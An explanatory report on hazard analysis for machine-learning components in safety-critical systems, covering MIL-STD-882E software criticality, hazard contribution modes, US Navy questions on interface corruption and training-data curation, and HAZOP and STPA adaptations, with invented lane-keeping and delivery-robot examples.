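# Interface Corruption and Training-Data Curation as Hazards for Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

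## How can bad data turn a learned component into a hazard?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and missile guidance. Engineers have become very good at building some of them. In *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), the National Academies calculate from 2022 figures that a person could fly on a commercial jet every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Engineers achieved that record largely with components whose intended behaviour they specified before building them. Machine learning introduces learned components, which are pieces of software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the pedestrian detector behind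 a car's camera and a function that estimates how far the car is from the edge of its lane.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which military engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The event itself is a mishap. *Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a delivery robot that rolls along the pavement too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. This condition is a hazard each time it occurs, even if the robot touches no one. The chapter also notes that software by itself cannot be unsafe, a point that tends to get lost in talk of "unsafe AI". Software contributes to harm by moving something, such as a wheel or a rudder, or by giving a person information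 on which they then act. Saying that a learned component becomes a hazard is therefore shorthand for saying that its output puts the whole system into a hazardous condition.

### Two routes for bad data

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, developers collect examples and label each one with the answer the component should give. For a pedestrian detector, an example might be a street photograph on which a person has drawn a box around every pedestrian. A loss function expresses the difference between the component's outputs and those answers as a single number. The training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the component's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights.

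Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They use the training data to fit the weights and the validation data to choose between candidate versions and settings. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate how the finished component will perform on inputs that played no part in fitting it. (Safety engineers also use "validation" for checking that a whole system suits its purpose, and the two senses often appear in the same document.) In the simplest case, the developers then freeze the weights and install the component. From then on, it receives its inputs through interfaces, the points where one piece of software passes data to another, such as a message from a sensor, a function call or a database query.

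```
BEFORE USE   recorded data → labels → training → weights

↓
IN USE       sensor or database → interface → learned component → output → machine or operator
```

Bad data can enter on either line of the drawing. On the upper line, a gap or mistake in the training examples ends up in the weights, so the component goes into service with wrong behaviour already fixed in it and produces wrong outputs even from sound inputs. The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the well-known example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied mainly on snow in the background to identify a bear. On the lower line, the weights may be good, but a message arrives late, altered or empty, and the component still computes an output unless someone has built in a check.

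A fault in the weights recurs whenever the situation that triggers it comes up and lasts until someone retrains the component, while a fault at an interface may come and go, as with a loose connector. The two can share a cause, because developers often record training data through the same sensors and databases that will later feed the component. A badly mounted camera, for example, can corrupt both the training data and the component's inputs in service.

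In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, US Navy safety analysts Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) concluded that with either interface corruption or poor curation (how people gather, organise and manage training data), a safety-critical learned function "could have a greater likelihood of becoming a hazard". This is an engineering judgement about the direction of an effect, based on analysis of a fictional program they were still building, without accident records or measured failure rates. The mechanism makes the direction plausible, but the claim does not establish how much likelier a hazard becomes or which route is worse.

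### Why ordinary software assurance fits poorly

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that sounds an alarm if a train door is open and the speed is above zero. A reviewer can compare that line with the written requirement. A tester can also apply Modified Condition/Decision Coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests meet that requirement and leave little doubt about how the rule behaves: door open and train moving, door shut and train moving, and door open and train standing.

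A neural network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic is right, and a handful of images may be enough to execute every branch. Neither check shows whether the component will mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post, because that depends on the weights. The National Academies consider it currently impossible to inspect a large network's internals for errors and gaps in coverage, though researchers are looking for ways to extract explanations from such networks.

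Testing every combination of inputs is also impractical. A component with only 17 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10^17 combinations, which would take about 3,200 years to test at a million tests a second. Nagy and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some designs, but consider it almost impossible in practice even for small ones.

The deeper problem is that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies explain, whereas each component in a conventional design has a written description of what it must do. The training examples are always an incomplete specification, since nobody can collect every camera image in combination with every possible laser scan of the same scene. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce a response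 between their labels. This is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

Training data serves as a specification for a learned component, so a wrong label is an error in the specification, and a road condition that nobody photographed is a missing requirement. In a conventional project, a reviewer has some chance of noticing a missing requirement by comparing the requirements document with a list of expected headings. A folder of two million images has no such document to check. This seems to be the strongest reason for treating curation as a matter of safety as well as quality.

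Verification therefore relies on testing. Mathematical methods can certify a network against some small, well-defined disturbances of its input, but the National Academies note that these methods cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. If the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples, they have the same gaps, and the component can score well on both. This is why the National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own data for verification.

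Error rates are another problem. The National Academies note that a 5 percent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety standards call for failure rates below one in a billion from the most critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because the first figure counts wrong answers per image and the second counts subsystem failures, but no sensible conversion would close the gap.

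Learned components may still have a place in such systems. *Safety* borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A thinner tank with a relief valve is safer than a thick one without a valve. Improving a learned component's accuracy is like thickening the walls. Finding where to put the equivalent of a valve requires starting from the system and its hazards.

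### Severity, control and the level of rigor

Under MIL-STD-882E, contractors identify hazards mainly through two analyses. In a functional hazard analysis, the contractor breaks the system into its major components, describes the function of each component and of the interfaces between them, and assesses the consequences of losing a function, of faulty or degraded operation, and of operation at the wrong time or out of sequence. The contractor then classifies each consequence by severity. A subsystem hazard analysis examines failure modes, timing errors, design defects and human errors within one subsystem, including single faults that disable the whole subsystem and common causes that disable several parts together. It also includes a check that the safeguards have not introduced new hazards.

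The lane-keeping car is not a military system, but it can illustrate both analyses. The functional analysis would show that a wrong distance to the lane line can cause the car to steer into the next lane. The subsystem analysis would identify possible causes of the wrong distance, such as an old camera frame or a kind of road missing from the training images.

For hardware, the Department of Defense rates risk by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. It does not trust that method for software, on the ground that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine at best and cannot come from historical data. Its substitute for probability is the degree of control that the software has. Severity runs from catastrophic (a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million) down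 to negligible. Control runs through five categories:

- Autonomous software controls safety-significant hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and intervene in time to prevent the mishap.
- Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act. The category also takes in displays that call for an immediate action by the operator.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that another party must complete, or supplies safety-critical information, and the system has several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition.
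- Influential software gives operators safety-related information, but they need not act on it to avoid a mishap.
- The last category has no safety impact.

Severity and control together give a software criticality index, in which 1 calls for the most work.

| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
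| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the depth and breadth of analysis and testing needed for enough confidence in the software. At index 1, the program must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. A low index means that the program must examine the design more closely, not that the design is bad.

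Nagy and colleagues found no problem with applying the functional hazard analysis to learned functions, because severity and control are the same whether a programmer or a training procedure produced the function. However, a learned function that could contribute to a death and has autonomous or semi-autonomous control receives an index of 1, which requires an analysis of the code that, for the reasons above, probably cannot be done in full. If the same function is part of a redundant arrangement, its index is 2 and the code analysis is not required. They therefore advise that, until better analysis techniques exist, the most effective step is to reduce the safety significance of the learned function, for instance by having a human or conventional software check it.

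The advice is sound but limited, because moving from index 1 to index 2 changes the protection around the network and leaves its weights as they were. That protection must be independent to justify index 2. A backup lacks the necessary independence if it reads the same corrupted message as the main component, or if it is a second network trained on the same flawed examples. Index 2 also still requires an analysis of the design, and Nagy and colleagues list as an open question what such an analysis could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

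MIL-STD-882E has another gap in its coverage of data. The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions and the data that enable a computer to perform its functions. Weights plainly fit this definition, but the training examples, which usually stay on the developer's servers, fit it much less clearly. A program might therefore complete every listed task without anyone opening the dataset.

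If a program leaves index 1 tasks incomplete, it must document a high risk, and the program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. A learned function that nobody has fully examined can still go into service if the right authority accepts the risk. The standard remains current. Its first set of changes appeared as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), and a safety supplement that the Air Force (2026) issued in May still cites it.

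### Four ways an output can contribute to a hazard

The level of rigor determines how much work a program must do, but it gives little guidance on what to look for in a learned component. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) offers a scheme that sorts hazardous outputs by two properties. An output is expected if it matches the performance that developers saw during validation, on the kinds of input that the requirements cover; otherwise it is unexpected. It is accurate if it falls within set bounds around a reference value, which is either the true answer or, where none exists, the best value according to the training objective; otherwise it is "with error". Combining the two properties gives four hazard contribution modes.

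Lane keeping illustrates both of the expected modes. In the expected and accurate mode, a road crew has removed the old lane markings but left traces of them, and the training data included no such roads. The component finds an old line and estimates the distance to it correctly, but the car may leave its lane. In the expected mode with error, the car is on an ordinary road. Small errors in the sensor readings, in the placement of the sensors and in the merging of their data add up, and the component places the line farther away than it is. The car then steers towards a line that is closer than the controller's figures indicate.

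An illustrative calculation shows how such an error can slip past a requirement. The numbers are invented, but their arrangement follows the scheme of Smith and colleagues. In a narrow lane, a controller steers so as to keep the outer wheel 0.10 m inside the line. An estimate that puts the line more than 0.10 m too far away uses up the whole clearance, so 0.10 m is the safety threshold. The written requirement, however, allows an error of 0.20 m. An estimate that is 0.15 m too long meets the requirement, and the wheel runs 0.05 m over the line. With a bound of 0.12 m for calling an estimate accurate, the possible cases are these:

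| Error in the estimated distance | Accurate (within 0.12 m)? | Meets the requirement (0.20 m)? | Safe? | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m too short | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| 0.08 m too long | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| 0.11 m too long | Yes | Yes | No | Expected and accurate |
| 0.15 m too long | No | Yes | No | Expected with error |
| 0.25 m too long | No | No | No | Expected with error |

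Only the last row is a failure in the usual sense of a broken requirement, so an engineer who counts broken requirements would miss the two rows above it. The first row, by contrast, is an inaccurate output that does no harm at this line because the error leaves the car more room.

The same example shows how bad data can lead to one result by two routes. Suppose the component's own error makes its output 0.07 m too long, which is safe. Corruption at the interface, such as an out-of-date calibration message about the camera's position, could add another 0.08 m and bring the total to 0.15 m. The total would also be 0.15 m if the annotators had drawn every lane line 0.08 m too far out and training had carried that offset into the weights. In both cases the test report could show an error of only 0.07 m, in the first because the test recordings came with a correct calibration, and in the second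 because the test labels contain the same offset as the training labels. Finding the first fault requires a test with a deliberately wrong calibration, and finding the second requires measuring the road itself.

Smith and colleagues illustrate unexpected and accurate output with an example of collision avoidance in an unmanned aircraft. Its developers use reinforcement learning, in which a component learns its behaviour by trial and error under a numerical reward. Banking left to avoid another aircraft earns the reward and is a good manoeuvre in many encounters. But when a human-piloted aircraft appears head on at short range, the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The human pilot does so, the unmanned aircraft banks left, and the two turn into each other's path. The unmanned aircraft's action is optimal under the reward used in training, and the fault lies in that reward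 or in a set of training encounters with too few meetings of this kind.

The remaining mode, unexpected with error, is the most familiar from public discussion of automated cars. Suppose a pedestrian detector performs well on average in validation but misses a person in dark clothing standing against an equally dark background in poor visibility, and the brakes do not engage. Developers could learn very little from the average about this failure, which Smith and colleagues describe as a rare case of dataset shift, a difference between the training data and the data met in use.

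The line between expected and unexpected is less firm than the four boxes suggest. Removed lane markings that were absent from the training data also look much like dataset shift, which would make the component's response to them unexpected. Smith and colleagues class this case as expected because the mode covers conditions that a safety analysis had identified as leading to hazards but that the developers left out of the data. They concede that the causes overlap. So the same gap in a dataset can fall under either heading, depending on whether somebody had foreseen the condition.

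The heading still matters because it affects the remedy. Engineers can prevent many of the foreseen failure modes by including the known conditions in the training and test data and penalising dangerous outputs during training. For unexpected modes, Smith and colleagues rely more on detection while the system runs and on an architecture that can recover. They do not claim the scheme is complete, their examples are hypothetical, and they assume that engineers can derive a component's safety threshold from the limits of the whole system, which is often the hard part.

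Accurate but hazardous output is especially hard for a monitor to detect. A monitor that checks only whether the distance to the lane line is plausible would miss the hazard on the road with the removed markings, since the distance is both plausible and correct. Smith and colleagues suggest running diverse implementations of the same function and checking whether they disagree. In this case, the second implementation would need a source of information other than painted lines, such as an up-to-date map or the paths of the cars ahead.

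## What do safety analysts ask about interfaces and training data?

To find such faults before a system enters service, an analyst has to know what to ask its developers. In 2021, the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees weapon safety for the US Navy, had no guidance on this. Nagy and Sivapragasam warned that the lack of guidance would prevent the Navy from certifying weapons with learned functions. The office funded a two-year project to develop some, and the project team invented an acquisition program, called a sandbox, to practise on. The program had stakeholder requirements, architecture diagrams and specifications for the interfaces between its parts. The team adapted the designs from real naval research.

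### A mission planner and two robots

In the invented program, two pickup trucks carry two walking robots part of the way to a single recipient. The robots walk the rest and must arrive at the same moment, each with a hazardous and valuable package. A mission planner chooses the robots and routes, considering crime, weather and human factors. Each robot follows satellite-navigation waypoints until it is within a set distance of the recipient. An image-recognition network then takes over and looks for the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared images. It may be raining, and some passers-by look very similar to the recipient.

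Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The recognition network can cause one by misreading a profile and mistaking a stranger for the recipient. The planner can cause one less directly, if a bad estimate of walking time, made before the robots set out, makes one of them late. The recipient will not wait for a second package, so the late robot may hand its package to somebody else.

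For their worked example, Nagy and Sivapragasam chose a small function inside the planner. It takes in 17 attributes from sensors and human operators and picks one of five classes, which correspond to loading the robots onto the trucks, driving, unloading, walking and handing over. The planner then fetches the matching meta-model, a table of statistics from earlier simulations, and uses it in choosing routes and robots. The example treats the function as a Naïve Bayes classifier, one of the simplest learned components, which gives each class *c* a score:

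score(*c*) = P(*c*) × P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*) × … × P(*x*₁₇ | *c*)

Here P(*c*) is the share of training samples that belong to the class, and P(*x*₁ | *c*) is the share of samples in that class whose first attribute has the observed value. The method picks the class with the highest score. Multiplying the shares is correct only if the attributes are independent within each class. The method is called naive because it makes this assumption, which is often false.

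Naïve Bayes served mainly to keep the example simple. The team also used its 15,000 training samples for logistic regression and random forest, and considered the safety questions independent of the choice of algorithm. Nagy (2021) explains in a companion paper, *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, that the samples came from simulations driven by a random generator. Nagy counted more than 9,000 combinations of attributes that could be present or absent across the five classes. That leaves fewer than two samples per combination on average, without counting the different values an attribute can take. Even for this toy function, developers must therefore decide which situations to sample.

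### Is learning needed, and must the function act alone?

Before asking about data, an analyst has to decide which functions to ask about. People disagree over what counts as AI, so Nagy and Sivapragasam avoid the argument by scoring each function on two criteria, with one point for each:

- The developers build the function from data approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, and not from an equation that accurately represents the physics.
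- The developers build the function from data samples that make up only part of the population of possible cases.

A function that scores 1 or 2 is an "AI Type" and needs the extra analysis. For the first criterion, the analyst can ask whether another developer might produce different statistics under the same conditions. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) gives two examples of approximation, an average speed that stands in for the actual speeds and the word "high" for every altitude above a threshold. For the second criterion, the analyst asks how large the whole population is. If a scatter plot already shows every point that will ever occur, the developer doesn't need to fit a line through it and can use ordinary code.

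The criteria also flag components that do not use machine learning. An ordinary calculation that uses an average speed scores a point, and so does a decision tree that developers drew up from interviews with experts. For a first filter, flagging too much is probably better than flagging too little, since a false alarm leads to little more than a conversation. The score is much less useful for ranking components, because almost any component trained on simulated data scores 2, whether it has 17 attributes or several million weights.

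Three recommendations each add a column to the functional hazard analysis. First, the analyst records the score and the intended algorithm. If the algorithm is a deep network, which Nagy and Sivapragasam define as one with three or more layers, the developer should also say whether there is enough training data and whether older methods were considered.

Second, the developer should justify using machine learning at all. Perhaps programmers could write the function from the same approximations, or split the cases into groups that ordinary rules can handle.

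The developer should justify the function's autonomy by documenting how a person or conventional equipment could check its output. If no check is possible, the developer should set out the function's limits, including its expected success rate, the origin and validity of its training data, and whether an independent reviewer will examine the training, validation and test data.

This order is sensible because a function that ordinary code can perform needs no training data. Having a person confirm the recipient's identity before the robot releases its package would also probably prevent more wrong deliveries than collecting more images.

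### Six questions about an interface

A function that still needs learning goes on to the subsystem hazard analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam keep the usual table and add a column headed "Focus", which groups the questions by subject. Six of them deal with corruption, and the analyst works through them for each interface that feeds the function. In paraphrase, with the purpose of each, they are:

1. Would corruption at this interface create variations in the data that call for additional training? The answer is yes or no. The purpose is to find inputs whose failure nobody considered when assembling the training data.
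2. If so, must the training data become significantly richer in composition or structure, and will their modality change? This brings out dependence on a single source, because the developers may have to add secondary or even tertiary ones.
3. Will the developers take these variations into account when selecting the "best" algorithm? Candidates that do equally well on clean data may differ a good deal on damaged data. Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest adjusting the algorithm's settings with the help of a ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the decision threshold moves.
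4. Will the developers need significantly more samples? A large total can hide a shortage of one kind, such as samples in which a primary attribute is absent and a secondary one has to take its place.
5. Will it be difficult to create or find enough data that replicate the corruption? Simulated corruption may be easy to produce, depending on the model. Live recordings may contain very little of it.
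6. Is there confidence that the added data will adequately represent the effects of the corruption? Developers can produce thousands of damaged samples that do not resemble the damage that occurs in use.

### One weather reading that stops arriving

In an invented example, one of the 17 attributes is rainfall along the route, which a weather service sends to the planner by radio. The link fails, the field stays empty, and the function picks the wrong meta-model. The planner then underestimates the walking time, and one robot arrives after the recipient has left. The analyst's table might read as follows.

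| Question | Answer for the rainfall reading | Effect on the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More training? | Yes. Every training sample has a rainfall value, but the planner will run without one. | Add samples with an empty rainfall field. |
| 2. Richer data, new modality? | Yes. The planner needs a backup, such as a camera on the truck. | Add a secondary attribute, and mix images with separate readings. |
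| 3. Choice of algorithm? | Yes. Naïve Bayes can leave one factor out of its product, while ordinary logistic regression needs a number in every field. | None, but compare the candidates with and without the reading. |
| 4. More samples? | Yes. The link fails in about 3 percent of planning runs. | Include at least 435 such samples in 15,000, spread over the five classes. |
| 5. Hard to obtain? | Empty fields are easy to simulate. Recordings of storms with a dead link are rare. | Rely mostly on simulation, and keep the few recordings for checking. |
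| 6. Representative? | Only if the fields go empty in the right weather. | Remove readings mainly from samples with heavy rain. |

The last row matters most. Suppose heavy rain falls in 10 percent of planning runs, and the link fails in 20 percent of those runs and 1 percent of the rest. Of 15,000 samples, 1,500 have heavy rain, and 300 of these are missing the reading, as are 135 of the other 13,500. Heavy rain therefore accounts for 300 of the 435 empty fields, or 69 percent.

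If a developer empties 435 fields at random, only about 44 of them (10 percent) will coincide with heavy rain. The resulting training set has the right number of empty fields and satisfies question 4, but the component will learn to associate empty fields with ordinary weather. In service, they usually occur during storms.

Some answers would require no change to the training set. If the planning software will not run without a fresh rainfall reading, the component never receives an empty field. The answer to question 1 is then no, and the delivery has to wait. A weakness of the sequence is that a mistaken "no" to question 1 can end the inquiry, because question 2 begins with "if yes". The analyst answers question 1 by judgement, with no prescribed test.

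The six questions also focus mainly on one remedy, training the component on corrupted data. In a separate list of best practices, Nagy and Sivapragasam ask whether the software filters its input, which could stop bad data before it reaches the component.

### Questions about curation

The curation questions begin with modality, the Navy work's term for where the attributes come from. In Modality 1, several sources each supply one or more attributes, as when radar, a communication link and a human operator fill separate fields. In Modality 2, a single source supplies all of them, as when a camera photographs a face. Modality 2 also includes feeds already fused from several sensors. Modality 3 combines the first two. In each case, the developer must make the training input match what the component will receive in use.

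The classification is useful because it indicates how a failure will appear in the component's input. In Modality 1, software can reject one bad field and keep the others. In Modality 2, a failing camera blurs the whole picture, so there may be no separate field to reject. Nagy (2021) suggests that a second algorithm, trained on a mixture of primary and secondary attributes, may have to take over when the first cannot reach its decision threshold. Nagy considers Modality 3 the hardest to reproduce realistically because separate fields and whole images can fail at the same time.

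Next, the analyst asks which attributes are primary and which are secondary. In the sandbox, each of the five classes had five or six primary attributes for normal conditions and four to six secondary ones as a backup. The team decided it did not need a tertiary group. The developer should rank the attributes separately for each class and explain how much more of the training data goes to the higher ranks. Nagy proposes two numerical measures to check whether the finished dataset follows the ranking.

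This advice can conflict with another of the Navy questions, which is whether the attributes are independent. Nagy points out that a smile moves both corners of the mouth, so a developer should not count the corners as two attributes. A backup rain gauge raises the same problem, because when both gauges work, Naïve Bayes counts nearly the same evidence twice and assigns too high a probability to its answer. A backup that gives separate evidence about the class avoids this but is harder to find.

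The Navy work distinguishes two reasons an attribute can be absent. Data are missing when the source has failed. In Nagy's example, a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, and software rejects the figure as impossible and leaves the field blank. Data are sparse when the source works but has nothing to report, such as a working radar with no target in range. Sparse data usually appear as a zero.

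The distinction is useful, but the sandbox software soon lost it. The software turned faulty values into blanks and sparse ones into zeros, then treated both as no input. A working radar that finds nothing still provides information, unlike a broken one. Zeros can also be real measurements. If the rainfall reading went through the same filter, the component could not distinguish a dry day from a day without a reading.

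Developers must then decide how many of the training samples should contain such gaps. Nagy wants the requirements document to specify a measurable ratio of faulty to normal samples, based on how often faults will occur in the field, rather than leaving it to the developer or to chance. The 2022 paper does not recommend a value or give a detailed method for estimating one, and its tables use letters as placeholders for each program's own numbers. That is reasonable, because a radio link in a storm and a cable inside a vehicle fail at very different rates. As the rainfall example shows, a program must specify the circumstances in which the faults occur as well as the ratio.

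Finally, Nagy asks how the curation process avoids "garbage in, garbage out" and how it defines garbage. The developer has to supply that definition. For the rainfall reading, it might cover any value that is below zero, more than 20 minutes old or missing a unit. Without a written definition, two engineers can clean the same dataset in different ways, and a tester has nothing to check either version against.

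### From questions to contract documents

Questions have little force if a contractor can decline to answer them. US defence contracts include a Contract Data Requirements List, which names the documents that the contractor must deliver. Nagy's 2022 paper proposes adding an AI Development Plan to that list, made up of five types of document:

- A justification report covers the AI Type score, the case for learning and the case for autonomy.
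- A best-practices report answers the questions on modality, curation, human oversight, and missing and sparse data.
- A measurement report gives figures for the quality and quantity of the training data.
- A test-readiness report explains how the program keeps test data away from the developers and tracks versions of the data and the model.
- A set of missing and sparse data tables states, for each class, the expected numbers of attributes, shares of samples, success rates and balance between classes.

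The last item is the most demanding. Each table of requirements has a matching table in which the developer records the actual results as the work proceeds, together with a permitted variance. One table calls for success rates with primary attributes alone, with secondary attributes alone, and with various mixtures. The developer must test the component in a degraded state to complete this table, so it provides evidence rather than only an explanation, which is all that many of the other questions produce.

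The test-readiness report also describes an interface fault that the rainfall example leaves out. If a supplier changes a message format without telling anyone, the component may treat that part of its input as missing or sparse, even though every sensor is working. Nagy calls this data drift and recommends versioning both data and models so that engineers can trace the problem and return to an earlier combination.

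The plan omits some of the 2021 material. The slides for the same talk, Nagy's *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022), list 14 level-of-rigor tasks, and only the first nine belong to the development plan. The six interface questions are in the format for the subsystem hazard analysis, which is task 13. The slides also define five levels of confidence by how many tasks a program completes, and a program can reach the middle level, "Confident", without task 13. A contract that copied the plan would therefore include many questions about curation and mention message corruption under backup attributes, but it would omit the six interface questions. Nagy presents the plan as a proposal and reports no contract that used it.

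### HAZOP and its guide words

Other safety analysts have adapted older methods to the same problem. The chemical industry developed Hazard and Operability Analysis, or HAZOP, in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a plant into parts called nodes and combines a property of each node, such as flow, with a guide word such as "no", "less", "late" or "part of". "No flow", for example, is a possible deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and ways to prevent it.

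Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, apply the method to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. They work at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the layers inside the network. They give some guide words new meanings. For example, "less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, now means too little data. They also add five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable", which refers to data that nobody can label.

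At the system level, one node is the flow of data from the camera to the classifier. Applying "no" to this node means that no data arrives, so the vehicle takes no action and drifts on the current. If the loss of sensor data is temporary, the remedies include an acoustic guidance system, a route planned in advance and a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain. For a permanent loss, the team proposes a monitor that checks for blank images. At the development level, applying "wrong" to labelling identifies low accuracy caused by human error, and one remedy is to check the labels. The same procedure covers both interfaces and curation, and it leads to remedies other than more training.

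Guide words would also improve the analysis of the rainfall reading. "No" covers the dead link, "late" covers this morning's figure arriving in place of a current one, "wrong" covers inches where the planner expects millimetres, and "perturbed" covers a forged reading. In the last three cases the field contains a believable number. The word "corruption" in the Navy questions is broad enough to include these cases, but the questions do not prompt an analyst to consider each one. The definitions of missing and sparse data do not help either, because a filter can recognise an impossible speed and blank it, but would not recognise a believable wrong number.

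Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of HAZOP guide words is quite subjective, and that their method links causes across the three levels only when experts happen to use identical words. The probabilities in their diagram of how causes and threats combine are only illustrative. Their method also has no equivalent of the Navy's required share of faulty samples, so a team could identify "no data from sensor" without telling the developers what share of the training set should contain that fault.

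### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram what controls what, including the people involved, and identify control actions that would be unsafe in some context. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could occur and derive requirements to prevent it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) stresses that STPA can find unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly.

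In the robot program, an analyst would begin with the planner releasing a route. Releasing a dry-weather route during heavy rain is unsafe. In one scenario, the rainfall feed has stopped and the planner still holds the last value. In another, an operator approves the route because the screen displays the old figure without a time. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* includes missing, delayed or unclear information to operators, as in the second scenario, among the deficiencies that STPA commonly considers. The Navy's six questions concern the data that reach the algorithm, so they would not lead an analyst to check the screen.

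*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) extends the method to software built around machine learning. It treats faulty information from such software as a hazard and counts a wide range of safeguards as controllers, from redundant sensors and input checks to staff training and government regulation. The method is labour-intensive. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Both papers propose using language models for part of the work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models run a small trial, in which one or two people analyse a single threat to learn how much work the method takes and what it finds.

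The method is also harder to apply to learned components, because an analyst cannot draw the control structure inside a neural network. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission instead of the network. In its example, which is close to the Navy's, a simulated drone learns by reinforcement to deliver a package in a forest while staying at least 0.25 m from obstacles. The researchers train one network for the entire flight, over 20 million time steps, then evaluate it separately on three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

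Under this method, engineers deliberately degrade the drone's inputs to find out how unsafe actions arise. They add increasing amounts of sensor noise, block up to half of the field of view and delay the sensor data by up to five frames. Other tests slow the drone's response to commands or add wind of up to 40 miles an hour. The results show the conditions in which the drone can operate safely and what to change in training. If landing is sensitive to wind, for example, the engineers can train with more varied wind or penalise hard touchdowns.

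In effect, this provides the test that the first Navy question lacks. An engineer can switch off the rainfall reading in simulation, count the wrong choices of meta-model and decide whether the component needs more training. The test is only as good as the simulated damage, so the sixth Navy question still applies. Senczyszyn and colleagues offer no formal guarantees, and their method currently relies on people to interpret the results.

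The methods complement each other fairly well. Analysts can use guide words to think of different kinds of corruption, STPA to connect them to a mishap, and the Navy questions to turn them into requirements for a dataset. A small program with time for only one method would probably do best with HAZOP, which Qi and colleagues consider easier to conduct and explain than STPA, and could supplement it with the Navy's table of success rates.

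### How far the Navy questions have been tested

There is little evidence that the Navy questions work. When the team published them, it had completed the design analysis of the sandbox's learned functions but was still implementing those functions, and Nagy's companion paper lists three of four research phases as complete. By 2022 the team had written code and a simulation of the delivery. A fictional program can show that analysts can apply the questions and that developers can answer them, but not which faults the questions miss, because the same team wrote the questions and invented the system and its faults.

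Another limitation is the exclusion of adversarial attacks. Nagy left them out of the 2021 research, reasoning that safety work on naval weapons had not typically included them, and wrote in 2022 that adversarial machine learning "is not considered a system safety issue". The boundary looks arbitrary in this program because the team treated package theft as a safety concern so that it could study the image network, while acknowledging that theft would normally be a security matter. The analysis therefore covers a thief who stops the robot in the street but not one who sends the planner a false rainfall reading.

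The 2022 plan makes the boundary between accidental faults and attacks less strict by including the question of how an adversary could exploit the model. It also suggests that training a component to tolerate unusual inputs may make it easier to deceive. For example, a phone that has learned to recognise its owner in a headband may also be more likely to accept someone else. Qi and colleagues avoid the boundary by recording attacks as threats in the same tables as accidental faults.

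None of the Navy papers compares programs that used the questions with programs that did not. A small study could give two teams the same component, with known faults planted in its data and interfaces, give only one team the questions, and count the faults each team finds. HAZOP and STPA have a much longer record in conventional engineering, but the evidence for their adaptations to learned components comes from case studies by the people who developed those adaptations. For now, the case for the Navy questions is that they take little effort to use and that several of them, such as the one about representative corruption, point to mistakes that are easy to make.

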